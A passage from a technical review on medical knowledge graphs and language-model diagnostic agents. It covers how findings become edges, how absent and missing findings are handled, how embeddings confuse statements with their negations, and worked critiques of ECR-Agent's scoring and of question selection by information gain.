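Language models can interpret such sentences without a fixed list of words, and can also propose links from memory. In *MedG–KRP*, Rosenbaum, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked three models to build a causal graph for each of 20 conditions. Each model named up to three causes and three effects of the condition, then did the same for each of its answers. It then checked every pair of concepts in both directions for further links.

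Medical students scored the 60 graphs for accuracy and completeness and rated GPT-4's highest. When Rosenbaum and colleagues compared the graphs with BIOS, a large biomedical knowledge graph, GPT-4 came last and PalmyraMed, a model fine-tuned for medicine, came first. The students' scores are probably the better guide to causal accuracy. The comparison counted an edge as correct if BIOS connected the two concepts directly or through up to five other concepts, whatever the direction of the links, so an arrow from a symptom to the disease that causes it would count as correct.

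A more recent study, *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* (2026), uses a stricter check for disease profiles written by language models. Two experts graded the profiles alongside reports from NORD, an American rare-disease organisation, without knowing the source of each. They assessed factual accuracy, completeness, usefulness and how well each profile captured the disease's distinctive features. This takes so much expert time that the check covered only four diseases. HPO covers nearly 8,000, according to *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2021*, so most of a graph on that scale would be used without such a review.

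### How one sentence becomes an edge

Errors can enter at every step between a paper and a graph. Take an invented sentence:

> Of 40 patients admitted with a pulmonary embolism, 8 had coughed up blood and none had lost weight unintentionally.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Coughing blood in 8 of 40, unintentional weight loss in 0 of 40 | Lists weight loss as a finding of pulmonary embolism |
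| Concept matching | Codes for coughing blood and for unintentional weight loss | Uses a code for any weight loss |
| Edge typing | Embolism *can cause* coughing blood; weight loss *looked for, not found* | Points the arrow from coughing blood to embolism |
| Merging | Adds the 40 patients to those from other studies | Counts them again from a review article |
| Provenance | Stores the paper, the sentence and the type of patient | Drops "admitted", so the 20% seems to apply to all patients |

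Extracting information from papers involves the same problems of negation and scope as extracting it from clinical notes. A program that counts words appearing together would probably link weight loss to pulmonary embolism if a sentence mentioned both, even if the sentence didn't say they were related.

Diseasomics deliberately makes an error in concept matching. Talukder and colleagues found 11 codes for weight loss, including "unintentional", "excessive" and "recent", and merged them into one. Merging simplifies searches but removes the distinction between unexplained weight loss, which a doctor treats as a possible sign of cancer, and successful dieting.

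Choosing the edge's type requires judgment because the sentence doesn't establish causation. Some of the eight patients who coughed up blood may also have had pneumonia. Talukder and colleagues avoid the problem by stating that their edges are associations and don't imply causation.

Merging databases can make one piece of evidence look like several. In 2013 most of HPO's frequencies came from Orphanet, another rare-disease database, so a program that combined the two and treated their agreement as confirmation would often be comparing a number with itself. Good records of where data originally came from prevent this and let developers remove every edge that depends on a retracted paper.

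If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 77% of edges would be free of errors.

### When no paper reports a link

A disease graph may lack an edge between a disease and a finding because researchers looked for the finding and no patient had it, because nobody looked, or because the text-mining program missed the paper that reported it. Only the first is evidence against a link, but all three look the same in most graphs. HPO's "excluded" class and PrimeKG's edges for absent findings can record the first case.

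A graph also needs to record the sample size behind a negative result. In the invented sentence, none of the 40 patients had lost weight. If 7% of all patients with pulmonary embolism lost weight, a sample of 40 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. Weight loss is therefore unlikely to be a frequent finding of pulmonary embolism, but the study doesn't show that it never occurs. A graph loses this information if it stores "excluded" instead of "0 of 40".

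A Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) annotation for a specific finding also applies to every more general one, so a patient with unintentional weight loss is also counted as having weight loss. This doesn't work for negative findings, just as ruling out one component of sleep disturbance doesn't rule out the others. If a program merges the codes for weight loss and unintentional weight loss, it will therefore record a patient without unintentional weight loss as having no weight loss at all.

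Even a correct exclusion may have no effect on the diagnosis. In QMR-DT's noisy-OR formula, an excluded finding would have a link strength of zero, which gives the same result as no arrow. The formula cannot represent a disease making a finding less likely.

Frequencies in competing diseases are also hard to find, since a paper usually describes patients with one disease. HPO can help where it has counts for both diseases being compared. *Prenatal phenotyping* reports that 3 of 56 patients with hydrolethalus syndrome had short fingers or toes, compared with nearly 100% of patients in most of the 484 other diseases with that annotation. Before priors are considered, the finding therefore favours one of those other diseases over hydrolethalus syndrome by about 19 to 1. In a graph with edges but no frequencies, the finding would count equally towards either disease.

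If the finding is absent, "nearly 100%" is too vague to use, because the likelihood ratio in favour of hydrolethalus syndrome is about 95 if the finding occurs in 99% of patients with the other disease, and about 950 if it occurs in 99.9%.

The choice of cases introduces a further bias. Talukder and colleagues argue that graphs mined from research papers over-represent complex and severe diseases. Rotmensch and colleagues point out that textbooks and journals often simplify their cases and give only the most typical symptoms. Neither source matches the mix of patients in an ordinary clinic, and a program that combines both can't correct for this unless it has a record of where each number came from.

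### A graph learned from patient records

Hospital records can supply what papers leave out, because they cover many diseases and include ordinary cases. Rotmensch and colleagues searched the notes from 273,174 visits to a Boston emergency department for 156 diseases and 491 symptoms, taken from a health graph that Google had compiled with the help of experts. Their program used a version of NegEx to detect negated mentions and then discarded them, so it treated a note that said "denies fever" the same as one that didn't mention fever.

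Rotmensch and colleagues then fitted three statistical models to the data. The best was noisy-OR, for which they chose the link strengths that made the recorded combinations of diseases and symptoms most probable. In the other two models, bone loss appeared as a symptom of shingles, because both are common in old age. Noisy-OR partly avoids such mistakes by modelling all of a patient's diseases together, but Rotmensch and colleagues still describe its links only as possibly causal.

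Physicians judged whether each disease causes the symptoms suggested for it. At a setting that found 60% of the true links, they judged 85% of the suggestions correct, including symptoms that the disease "rarely" causes. At a setting that found 50%, the figure was 87%. An automatic comparison with Google's graph counted only 23% of the suggestions as correct at the 50% setting. Much of the gap comes from true symptoms that Google's graph leaves out, which the comparison counted as errors.

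The program also missed symptoms that doctors write in several ways. It dropped 34% of the symptoms in Google's graph because they had fewer than ten mentions. One was the well-known bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which appears in notes as "bullseye", "bull eye" and other variants.

Using only positive mentions works reasonably well for finding edges, but it loses a lot of information about how often findings occur. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and their notes record fever for 30, record no fever for 50 and don't mention fever for 20. If the notes are right, between 30% and 50% of the patients had a fever. Without the records of no fever, the possible range is 30% to 100%. A program that assumes the other 70 patients had no fever will estimate 30%, the lowest possible value.

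When a graph underestimates how often a disease causes a finding, the absence of that finding counts for too little. In Rotmensch and colleagues' graph, the link from appendicitis to abdominal pain has a strength of 0.361. Suppose that 90% of patients with appendicitis have abdominal pain, and that the program finds a mention of it for 40% of those patients. The learned strength would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. An explicit denial of abdominal pain should multiply the odds of appendicitis by 0.1, but a program that used the learned strength would multiply them by 0.64.

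Rotmensch and colleagues used the strengths to rank edges, which doesn't require the strengths to be true frequencies. A problem arises if someone else imports the graph and treats them as true frequencies. Keeping the negated mentions, which NegEx had already found, would have reduced this problem.

### Do language models propose the right causal edges?

Researchers test whether a language model can build a causal graph by giving it the variables from a graph that experts have already drawn and comparing its arrows with theirs. In an early test, described in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, Long, Schuster and Piché (2023) had GPT-3 judge every possible arrow in four small medical graphs. Its answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Adding "According to medical doctors" raised its accuracy from 33% to 83% on a graph about alcohol but lowered it from 67% to 33%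 on one about diabetes.

Later models are more advanced, but they propose too many edges when asked about one pair of variables at a time. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested this with GPT-4o mini on Child, a 20-variable graph for heart disease in newborns. In one run the model proposed 134 edges, including about 18 of the 25 correct ones. A model that judges pairs separately has trouble telling a direct cause from an indirect one, because it doesn't see the whole graph.

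In Nagesh and colleagues' own method, the model proposes three complete graphs. A program scores them, the model merges the best two and edits the result, and the program removes any loops. The average F1 score over five runs was 0.69 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease but 0.30 on the Child graph.

A model may score well because it has memorized the published graph. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving models a dataset's name and its paper's title, then asking them to list the dataset's variables. GPT-4o listed all 11 variables of Sachs, a popular dataset on proteins in cells, but at most four for any other graph. Batool and colleagues therefore left Sachs out of their main results. The test can't rule out that a model has seen the causal links without memorizing the exact variable names.

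Prior exposure to a graph doesn't guarantee success either. The Child graph has appeared in many publications, yet the models did worse on it than on the less familiar Alzheimer's graph. Someone building a disease graph wants a model that already knows medicine, so exposure to the facts isn't a problem. But scores on well-known examples are weak evidence of how a model will perform on diseases for which it has seen few texts.

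Patient data can provide a second opinion. Batool and colleagues' system, LLM-CR, builds one graph with GPT-4o and another with a statistical method, and keeps the edges on which they agree. It gives each disputed edge a score:

score = 0.40 × fit + 0.25 × remaining dependence + 0.35 × model support

The first term measures whether the edge improves the statistical fit enough to justify a more complicated graph. The second measures whether the edge explains a relationship, linear or nonlinear, that the existing edges don't. For the third, GPT-4o judges the edge ten times, and its support counts for less if its explanations are inconsistent. LLM-CR puts the terms on a common scale before adding them, and accepts the edge if the score is positive and the edge doesn't create a loop. If the two graphs point an edge in opposite directions, LLM-CR keeps the direction with the higher score. At the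 end, it can also add edges that were in neither graph if GPT-4o strongly supports them and they score well.

The table shows F1 scores for the four medical graphs in the main test. GPT-4o had descriptions of the variables.

| Graph | Variables | Data alone | GPT-4o alone | LLM-CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 11 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| Walking patterns | 8 | 0.786 | 0.257 | 0.683 |
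| Coma | 5 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.978 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 9 | 0.335 | 0.673 | 0.881 |

Combining the data with GPT-4o's judgments helped in three of the four cases. The exception was walking patterns, where GPT-4o's judgments were so poor that using the data alone worked better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do less harm there.

The method would probably be harder to use for a graph as large as QMR-DT. Asking about each disease-finding pair ten times would take about 22 million answers. The statistical half of the method also needs the same variables measured in every patient, but most findings are missing from clinical records. If doctors record a finding more readily in some diseases than in others, the data can support a false edge or contradict a true one, and the score doesn't correct for this.

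A graph with a good overall score can also be wrong about the edge that matters most. In Nagesh and colleagues' Alzheimer's graph, a patient's sex affects the result of a memory and thinking test through brain volume. They estimated this effect using each proposed graph and compared the conclusion with the one from the experts' graph. Of the three methods they tried with GPT-4o mini, their own had the best average F1 score but led to the wrong conclusion in all five runs. This was mostly because its graphs had no arrow from sex to anything else.

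## How does a language-model agent reason over a three-state graph?

ECR-Agent, the program that Chen and colleagues built alongside the MedEinst test cases, weighs present, absent and missing findings without any stored probabilities. A language model, Qwen3-32B, decides how each finding bears on each candidate disease. A formula then counts those decisions, and the model chooses the diagnosis. The program works through a case in eight steps:

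1. The model reads the case and lists five candidate diseases.
2. Separately, it extracts the patient's findings and gives each one a status.
3. The program fetches a stored disease graph for each candidate and matches its findings to the patient's.
4. It searches PubMed and OpenTargets for more findings that support a candidate or help to tell the candidates apart.
5. The model labels the edges between the patient's findings, the expected findings and the diseases.
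6. The program looks for expected findings that the patient's list lacks, and the model rereads the case for each of them.
7. The formula gives each disease a score.
8. The model audits the evidence and picks a diagnosis.

### Candidates and findings

The list of candidates is the model's intuitive answer, given after it writes out some reasoning. Chen and colleagues chose five candidates by trial, to include both the correct disease and the one likely to be mistaken for it without too much computation. The later steps don't add candidates, so the program can't diagnose a disease that isn't on the list. QMR-DT, by contrast, calculates a probability for each of its 534 diseases.

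The extraction step doesn't use the candidate diagnoses, so that the model's first guess doesn't influence which facts it extracts. Each entry contains the finding in standard medical wording, the patient's original words and a status. A doctor can check the status against the original words.

The list of words that allow the model to mark a finding absent ("no", "denies" and "without") is too short. It covers neither of the absent findings in the opening case of the 22-year-old man with chest pain, who has "not traveled out of the country" and whose pain radiates to "nowhere". A capable model would probably mark both absent anyway, but it would be safer to tell it to look for any statement that the patient does not have the finding.

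Missing findings enter the graph only in step 6, when the program compares the patient's findings with those expected for each disease.

### Matching and edges

A stored disease graph contains symptom nodes, which came from earlier patients, and knowledge nodes, which came from the medical literature. In step 3 the program compares each stored symptom with the patient's findings by converting both into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

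cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity is above 0.9, the program merges the stored symptom with the patient's finding. Otherwise, it removes the stored symptom from the patient's graph.

This removal affects missing findings because the program later checks for them by going through the knowledge nodes. If the stored graph for pulmonary embolism has "swollen leg" as a knowledge node, the lack of a recorded swollen leg can count against embolism. If "swollen leg" is only a symptom node, the program deletes it and the missing finding has no effect. The weight of a missing finding can therefore depend on where the program first obtained information about it.

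Step 4 adds knowledge nodes of two types. A pivot node is a finding that favours one candidate disease over another. A general node is a typical feature that supports a disease without separating it from the other candidates. The model finds the pivots by analysing each candidate in turn and then comparing them all. For each pivot, it lists the candidates that the finding supports and those it rules out.

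The model then chooses among five relations:

| Relation | What it connects | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Patient's finding and knowledge node | The patient fits the description |
| Conflict | Patient's finding and knowledge node | The patient contradicts the description |
| Support | Knowledge node and disease | The finding counts for the disease |
| Rule out | Knowledge node and disease | The finding counts against the disease |
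| Penalty | Shadow node and disease | The disease leads one to expect a finding that the case text doesn't contain |

The young man's old clot, for example, *matches* the knowledge node "history of deep vein thrombosis", which *supports* pulmonary embolism. If he had denied being short of breath, his denial would *conflict* with the node "sudden breathlessness", which also supports embolism. No relation has a number for how often the finding occurs in the disease.

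### Shadow nodes

In step 6, the program assumes that the patient has a candidate disease, lists the findings expected with that disease, and checks whether each one is among the patient's findings. If one is not, the model rereads the case text to look for it. If the model finds it, the program adds it to the patient's findings. Otherwise, the program creates a shadow node with a penalty edge to the disease.

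Rereading the note is a sensible precaution because looking for one named finding is easier than listing every finding. It can recover a finding that the model missed, but not one that the doctor left out.

The second reading can also introduce an error. The published algorithm has two outcomes, found and not found, but a finding can be present, absent or missing. Suppose the extraction step overlooked "denies coughing up blood" and the model comes across it on the second reading. Unless the model checks whether the finding is present or absent, the program will add it as though the patient had coughed up blood.

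### The score

The program calculates a score S for each disease d:

S(d) = w_m × N_match − w_c × N_conflict − w_s × N_shadow

N_match, N_conflict and N_shadow are the numbers of matching, conflict and penalty edges. The developers choose the three weights, w_m, w_c and w_s. Every conflict carries the same penalty weight, w_c, and every shadow node carries w_s.

A points system could rank diseases the same way a probabilistic network does if each finding's points were the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The network multiplies a disease's odds by a likelihood ratio for each independent piece of evidence, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition. QMR-DT's multipliers for an absent finding range from 0.015 to 0.975, so the most informative absent finding should subtract about 166 times as many points as the least informative, but ECR-Agent's formula subtracts w_c for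 either.

Missing findings have the same problem, and reportability complicates it further. Chen and colleagues justify the penalty by treating the probability that a patient with the disease has an expected finding missing as about zero. That is reasonable only if nearly all patients with the disease have the finding and nearly all notes about them mention it. The formula subtracts w_s both for an unmentioned rash and for dry mouth that a form didn't list. By the silence ratios calculated earlier, the penalty for the rash should be more than 80 times as large, if the disease always causes the finding and its rivals never do.

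A further weakness is that the formula doesn't adjust for the size of the graph. In an invented example, disease X has 12 expected findings and disease Y has three. A short note mentions five of X's findings and two of Y's. With all weights set to 1:

S(X) = 5 − 7 = −2

S(Y) = 2 − 1 = 1

The program ranks Y above X, although the patient has more of X's findings. The seven missing findings may only show that the note is short and that X's graph is thorough. Adding correct findings to a disease's graph can therefore make the program less likely to diagnose that disease.

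### The audit

In the last step, the model receives the graph's evidence and scores, its own first guess and some similar cases that the program solved earlier. The prompt tells it to apply three tiers of rules in order:

1. If a disease requires an essential symptom and the patient's status for that symptom is "Absent", the disease is disqualified.
2. A disease with a matched pivot finding beats a disease that only general findings support.
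3. If the choice is still open, the model picks the disease that explains the most findings with the fewest unexplained conflicts. Shadow nodes also count here.

The score and the tiers treat absent and missing findings differently:

| State of an expected finding | Effect on the score | Effect in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, essential to the disease | Minus w_c | Disqualifies the disease |
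| Absent, not essential | Minus w_c | Counts as a conflict in the tie-breaker |
| Missing, essential or not | Minus w_s, if the second reading doesn't find it | Counts only in the tie-breaker |

In the audit, a missing finding can't disqualify a disease, however important the finding is, so a short note alone will not eliminate the correct diagnosis. The score lacks this safeguard, so enough shadow nodes can push any disease to the bottom.

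The disqualification rule could remove the correct disease because of a single finding wrongly recorded as absent. Some denials in notes probably concern symptoms that nobody asked about, as Berdahl and colleagues' recordings suggested. The rule also depends on the model's judgment of which findings are essential, and few diseases cause any one symptom in every patient. QMR-DT instead divides the disease's odds by a large number, which keeps the disease under consideration if either the record or the judgment is wrong.

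The two methods can also give different results. With unit weights, a disease with five matches and one conflict scores 4 and outranks one with three matches. If the conflict is over an essential symptom, tier 1 eliminates the disease that the score ranks first. The prompt instructs the model to follow the tiers strictly, so the tiers should prevail, but the model also receives the scores.

### Case 100473: a clot or a collapsed lung?

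Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with two versions of the young man's case, number 100473. In the original, he has previously had a spontaneous pneumothorax (a lung that collapsed without an injury), and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered version, he has previously had a deep vein thrombosis instead, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. Everything else is the same, including the relative who had a pneumothorax. The model's first guess for the altered version was still pneumothorax, and the audit changed it to pulmonary embolism.

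The published "Evidence Balance Sheet" lists the evidence behind this change:

| Candidate | Expected finding | Type | Relation to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | Past deep vein thrombosis | Pivot | Match |
| Embolism | Sudden breathlessness with a fast heart rate and low oxygen | Pivot | Match |
| Embolism | Sharp chest pain, worse on breathing in | Pivot | Match |
| Embolism | Sudden breathlessness | General | Match |
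| Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax visible on imaging | Pivot | Missing |
| Pneumothorax | Past pneumothorax and a family history of it | General | Match |
| Pneumothorax | Sudden chest pain, worse on breathing in | Pivot | Match |
| Pneumothorax | Past deep vein thrombosis | Pivot | Rule out |

With all three weights set to 1, embolism scores 4 for its four matches. Pneumothorax scores 1, for two matches minus one shadow node. The formula has no term for "rule out", but if the program counts it as a conflict, pneumothorax scores 0. Embolism would score higher with any positive weights, because it has more matches and no shadow nodes or conflicts.

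Several of the entries are unjustified, however. The shadow node penalises pneumothorax because the text mentions no imaging, but it doesn't penalise pulmonary embolism, which doctors also normally confirm with imaging. The case format includes only symptoms and medical history, so the lack of an X-ray result is not evidence about the man's lungs. The original version has no imaging result either, so the same penalty could count against pneumothorax where it is the correct diagnosis.

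A past clot does not rule out pneumothorax, because people who have had a clot can also have a collapsed lung. The clot makes pneumothorax less likely only by making embolism more likely. For example, if the two diagnoses start out equally likely and a past clot is ten times as common in patients with embolism as in patients with pneumothorax (both numbers are invented), the clot lowers the probability of pneumothorax from 50% to about 9%. A doctor would still want to check for it. In the audit log, Chen and colleagues write that the clot rules out pneumothorax "as a primary cause", but the edge in the graph lacks that qualification.

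The sheet also lists a past pneumothorax for the man, but the altered text now mentions only a relative's. The entry combines personal and family history, so a program that finds the relative's pneumothorax may accept the whole entry. This resembles recording a sister's heart attack as the patient's own. Here the error supports the wrong diagnosis, so it did not cause the program's success.

Finally, the sheet counts sudden breathlessness twice for embolism, once alone and once combined with the fast heart rate and low oxygen. It doesn't count the combination for pneumothorax, although the audit log lists it as supporting both diagnoses.

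Correcting these entries changes the result:

| Version of the sheet, with unit weights | Embolism | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| As published, ignoring "rule out" | 4 | 1 |
| As published, counting "rule out" as a conflict | 4 | 0 |
| Without the imaging penalty and "rule out", and with the breathlessness entry counted once for each disease | 3 | 3 |

In the corrected version, chest pain, breathlessness and one item of history count toward each disease: the man's own clot for embolism and his relative's collapsed lung for pneumothorax. The score gives these two items equal weight. The man also smokes, which raises the risk of a spontaneous pneumothorax, but smoking isn't on the sheet. Counting it would put pneumothorax ahead by 4 to 3.

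The audit's second tier handles this better if the pivots are right. In the published sheet, both diseases have a matched pivot, so the rule as worded doesn't separate them. But sharp chest pain fits both diseases and should not be a pivot for either, nor should breathlessness. That leaves the past clot as the only matched pivot, so the rule selects embolism. The program probably reached the right answer for this case, but the importance of the clot justifies that answer, not the missing X-ray or the claim that a clot excludes a collapsed lung.

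The audit's published log, which Chen and colleagues call "reconstructed", also confuses absent findings with missing ones. It considers the lack of imaging under tier 1, the check for fatal conflicts, though that tier applies only to findings that the patient explicitly does not have. The log labels the imaging as missing and does not disqualify pneumothorax for that reason, so the confusion did no harm here. Neither of the man's two absent findings appears on the sheet, though his lack of recent foreign travel is weak evidence against embolism, since long journeys raise the risk of clots. The case therefore doesn't show how well the program uses explicitly absent findings.

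### Can similarity matching confuse a finding with its negation?

ECR-Agent's matching rule compares the embeddings of two findings, and its formula doesn't include their status, so how it handles a denied fever depends on which text the program embeds. If the program embeds "fever" and stores "Absent" in a separate field, the finding will match a stored "fever" perfectly, and the program must then carry the status over to the merged node. If it embeds "no fever", the finding will still match "fever" unless the embedding model places the two phrases far enough apart.

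Embedding models often don't distinguish a statement from its denial, because they learn what words mean from the words around them, and a statement and its denial appear in similar surroundings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have a high cosine similarity despite their opposite meanings.

The same problem has been found in medical text. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared 13 pairs of sentences that differed by a negation with 11 pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. All six models tested gave the negated pairs a higher average similarity. With one model, the average was 0.936 for the negated pairs and 0.568 for the similar ones. *No means 'No'* (Tiwary, Madhubalan and Gautam, 2022)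 tested three models trained on biomedical papers, and each gave a similarity of about 0.99 to a sentence and its negation.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports the same weakness in newer general-purpose models. Its opening example compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine models, the paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95 and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. With ECR-Agent's cutoff of 0.9, all nine would accept the negation, but only three would accept the paraphrase. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had judged very similar, the original pair scored higher than the negated one 77% of the time, so the opening example is worse than average.

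The same cutoff that can count a denied symptom as a match can also reject a symptom the patient reported. If a stored graph has "pain on deep inspiration" and the patient's entry is "chest hurts when breathing in", a similarity of 0.88 would make the program discard the stored symptom. If the finding is also a knowledge node and the second reading fails to find it, it could later produce a shadow node, so that a reported finding is treated as missing.

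The strongest evidence about fixed similarity cutoffs comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), which audits programs that use them to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One program checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it detected none. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug" in an instruction about participants with chest tightness, the similarity was still 0.96. The program's cutoff was 0.60, but a higher one would not have solved the problem, because even the best cutoff, chosen with the answers known, gave a balanced accuracy below 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. The program was also poor at detecting changed quantities and units, which would matter for telling "fever for two days" from "fever for two weeks".

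Frias also found that the two best embedding models represent negation to some extent. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by changing most of the words, so tests that compare ordinary reversals with ordinary paraphrases partly measure how many words changed. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of shared wording, these two models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. A single cutoff uses this information poorly, because the best cutoff varies with how much wording the texts share. Frias's test sets had only ten pairs of each kind, and one program's results can't give an error rate for another.

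None of these experiments tested ECR-Agent itself. Most used whole sentences, and the results may differ for the short labels in a graph. When Chen and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in July 2026, the abstract still described the source code as "to be released", so outsiders could not yet check how the program combines wording and status. ECR-Agent can also catch a mistake at a later step, when Qwen3-32B labels the patient's findings as matching or conflicting with the knowledge nodes.

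A language model's judgment helps but does not fully solve the problem. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) describes a small test in which models rated the similarity of radiology reports that differed by one negation. Llama 3.1 did best but still tended to rate the reports as too similar. That model dates from 2024, and newer models read negation much better, as Weng and colleagues' radiology results showed, but the false match for a past pneumothorax in case 100473 still got through.

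Retraining is another option. Tiwary and colleagues trained their three models further on about 57,000 sentence pairs, many with opposite meanings, which lowered the similarity between sentences and their negations. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* also reports large improvements on negation tests after training on examples written by a language model. Cao left the models unchanged and gave more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation, but recommends using these weights only for tasks that depend on negation, because topic search works better without them.

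Switching to a better embedding model may not be enough. When Frias replaced the audited program's embedding model with one of the two that had best separated reversals, the program still did no better than guessing on new examples.

A simpler solution for a three-state graph is for the program to remove the negation from the wording, match only the finding, and then compare the statuses by a fixed rule. A patient's "fever, absent" would match the stored "fever", and the rule would mark the edge as a conflict. ECR-Agent already stores the status separately, so its design would need little change.

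The same problem can affect searches for similar cases and for literature. The two versions of case 100473 differ in one line, so a search by embeddings would treat them as near-duplicates despite their different diagnoses. If the case library contained the original version, the program might retrieve it as a precedent for diagnosing pneumothorax in the altered one. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, 2026) used embeddings to search for biomedical papers that contradict a given claim. The more elaborate of its embedding methods had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, equivalent to always ranking the first correct paper about 43rd. ECR-Agent sends structured queries to PubMed instead, which may avoid this failure.

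### How solved cases change the disease graphs

ECR-Agent builds its disease graphs from training cases with known diagnoses. Chen and colleagues used 853 cases, with at most 20 for each of the 49 diseases. GPT-5 acts as a critic, a second model that comments on the first one's work. For each case:

1. ECR-Agent works through the steps above and gives a diagnosis.
2. If the diagnosis is wrong, GPT-5 gives feedback and ECR-Agent tries again, up to a limit of three rounds.
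3. If the diagnosis is right, the program merges the case's graph into the stored graph for that disease. The first solved case supplies the initial graph.
4. GPT-5 edits the merged graph to consolidate what the cases have in common.
5. The program also saves the case, the diagnosis and the reasoning in a library, from which it later retrieves similar cases.

If all three rounds fail, the program discards the case. This keeps failed reasoning out of the graphs, but it may also exclude the cases that would improve them most. If the program fails mainly on unusual cases, its graph for a disease will describe the typical patient and produce more shadow nodes for the next unusual patient, whose record lacks the typical findings.

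Twenty cases are also too few to show what a disease rarely causes, though the literature search can fill some of these gaps.

The merging step also risks mixing facts about a patient with knowledge about a disease. In the published algorithm, the program merges a graph that includes the patient's shadow nodes. A shadow node records that one text didn't mention a finding, which is not a fact about the disease. GPT-5 would have to identify and remove these nodes when it edits the graph.

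Before merging a case's graph, the program checks only that the diagnosis is correct, and a graph can lead to the right disease through a wrong edge. If a training case produced the same balance sheet as case 100473, the program would accept it, and the claim that a past clot rules out pneumothorax could enter its stored knowledge unless GPT-5 caught it. The error would then count against the correct diagnosis in a later patient who has a pneumothorax and has had a clot. Chen and colleagues could reduce this risk by having a clinician review each "rule out" edge and by storing with it the number of cases and the papers that support it.

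## How does an agent decide which missing finding to look for?

ECR-Agent can only reread a fixed text, so a finding that the text leaves out stays missing. A program that can question the patient or order tests could look for each missing finding. But most of the 22-year-old man's missing findings, such as his hearing or the state of his toenails, would not help to tell a clot from a collapsed lung.

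### Expected information gain

One way to compare questions is to calculate how much each should reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the candidate diseases, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 if one disease is certain, 1 bit if two diseases are equally likely and 2 bits if four are. The expected information gain of a yes-or-no question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

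gain = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after "yes") + P(no) × H(after "no")]

Diseases D and E from the earlier example are equally likely, so H is 1 bit. The program can look for either the finding that occurs in 80% of patients with D and 20% of those with E, or a rarer finding that almost never occurs in E.

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with D who have it | 80% | 20% |
| Patients with E who have it | 20% | 1% |
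| Chance of a "yes" | 50% | 10.5% |
| Probability of D after "yes" | 80% | 95% |
| Probability of D after "no" | 20% | 45% |
| Expected information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.08 bits |

A "yes" to the rare finding is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20 instead of 4. But about nine patients in ten will say "no", which hardly changes the probability of either disease, so it is better to ask about the common finding. Asking about a finding that occurs in 90% of patients with either disease has zero gain, however typical it is of both.

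The patient also has to be able to answer. If only half of patients could say whether they have the common finding, and that ability did not depend on their disease, the expected gain would fall by half.

QMR-DT stores the frequencies needed to calculate expected gain, so it could in principle use that measure to rank its missing findings. This isn't possible with a graph that has edges but no frequencies. The agents described below rely on a language model's judgment, fixed rules or both, and none of them calculates expected gain.

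### Cost and risk

Information gain doesn't include the cost of a test or what the doctor will do with the result. If leaving D untreated does 100 units of harm and treating a patient who doesn't have D does 10, treatment is the better choice when the probability of D is above 1/11, or about 9%.

A "no" to the common finding lowers the probability of D only to 20%, so the doctor would treat the patient whatever the answer. Asking this question alone therefore has no value for the decision, despite its higher gain. Two independent "no" answers like this would lower the probability to about 6%, so the question could still be worth asking as part of a series.

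The doctor can also order a scan that is positive in 98% of patients with D and 5% of patients with E. A negative scan lowers the probability of D to about 2%, so the doctor can withhold treatment.

| Plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Treat without a scan | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Scan, and treat only if positive | 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.25 |

The scan is worth doing if its price, delay and radiation together amount to less than 3.75 units. Many agents limit only the number of questions or tests, so asking about a cough counts as much as taking a biopsy.

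### Graph of States

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of States*, describe an agent that builds its graph while it investigates. The graph has three types of node:

- A symptom node holds what the patient reported at the start.
- A hypothesis node holds a possible diagnosis and a confidence score.
- An evidence node holds a result that the program has looked up.

"Derive" edges lead from symptoms to the first hypotheses, and "refine" edges lead from a broad hypothesis to a narrower one. "Support" and "refute" edges lead from evidence to a hypothesis. The graph therefore has a node for a test result that counts against a diagnosis, but not for a finding that nobody has looked for. Such a finding can't lower a disease's score, as ECR-Agent's shadow nodes can.

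One language-model agent plays the primary physician and directs three others, which play a laboratory physician, a pathologist and a radiologist. They work in a loop:

1. The physician agent proposes broad hypotheses, which form level 1.
2. The program makes the hypothesis with the highest confidence at the current level its focus.
3. The physician agent plans which results to look for, and the other three retrieve them.
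4. The physician agent adds the evidence to the graph and revises the confidence scores.
5. A set of fixed rules, the state machine, decides whether to stay at this level, go deeper or go back.

To go deeper, the leading hypothesis has to pass two thresholds:

P₁ − P₂ > δ

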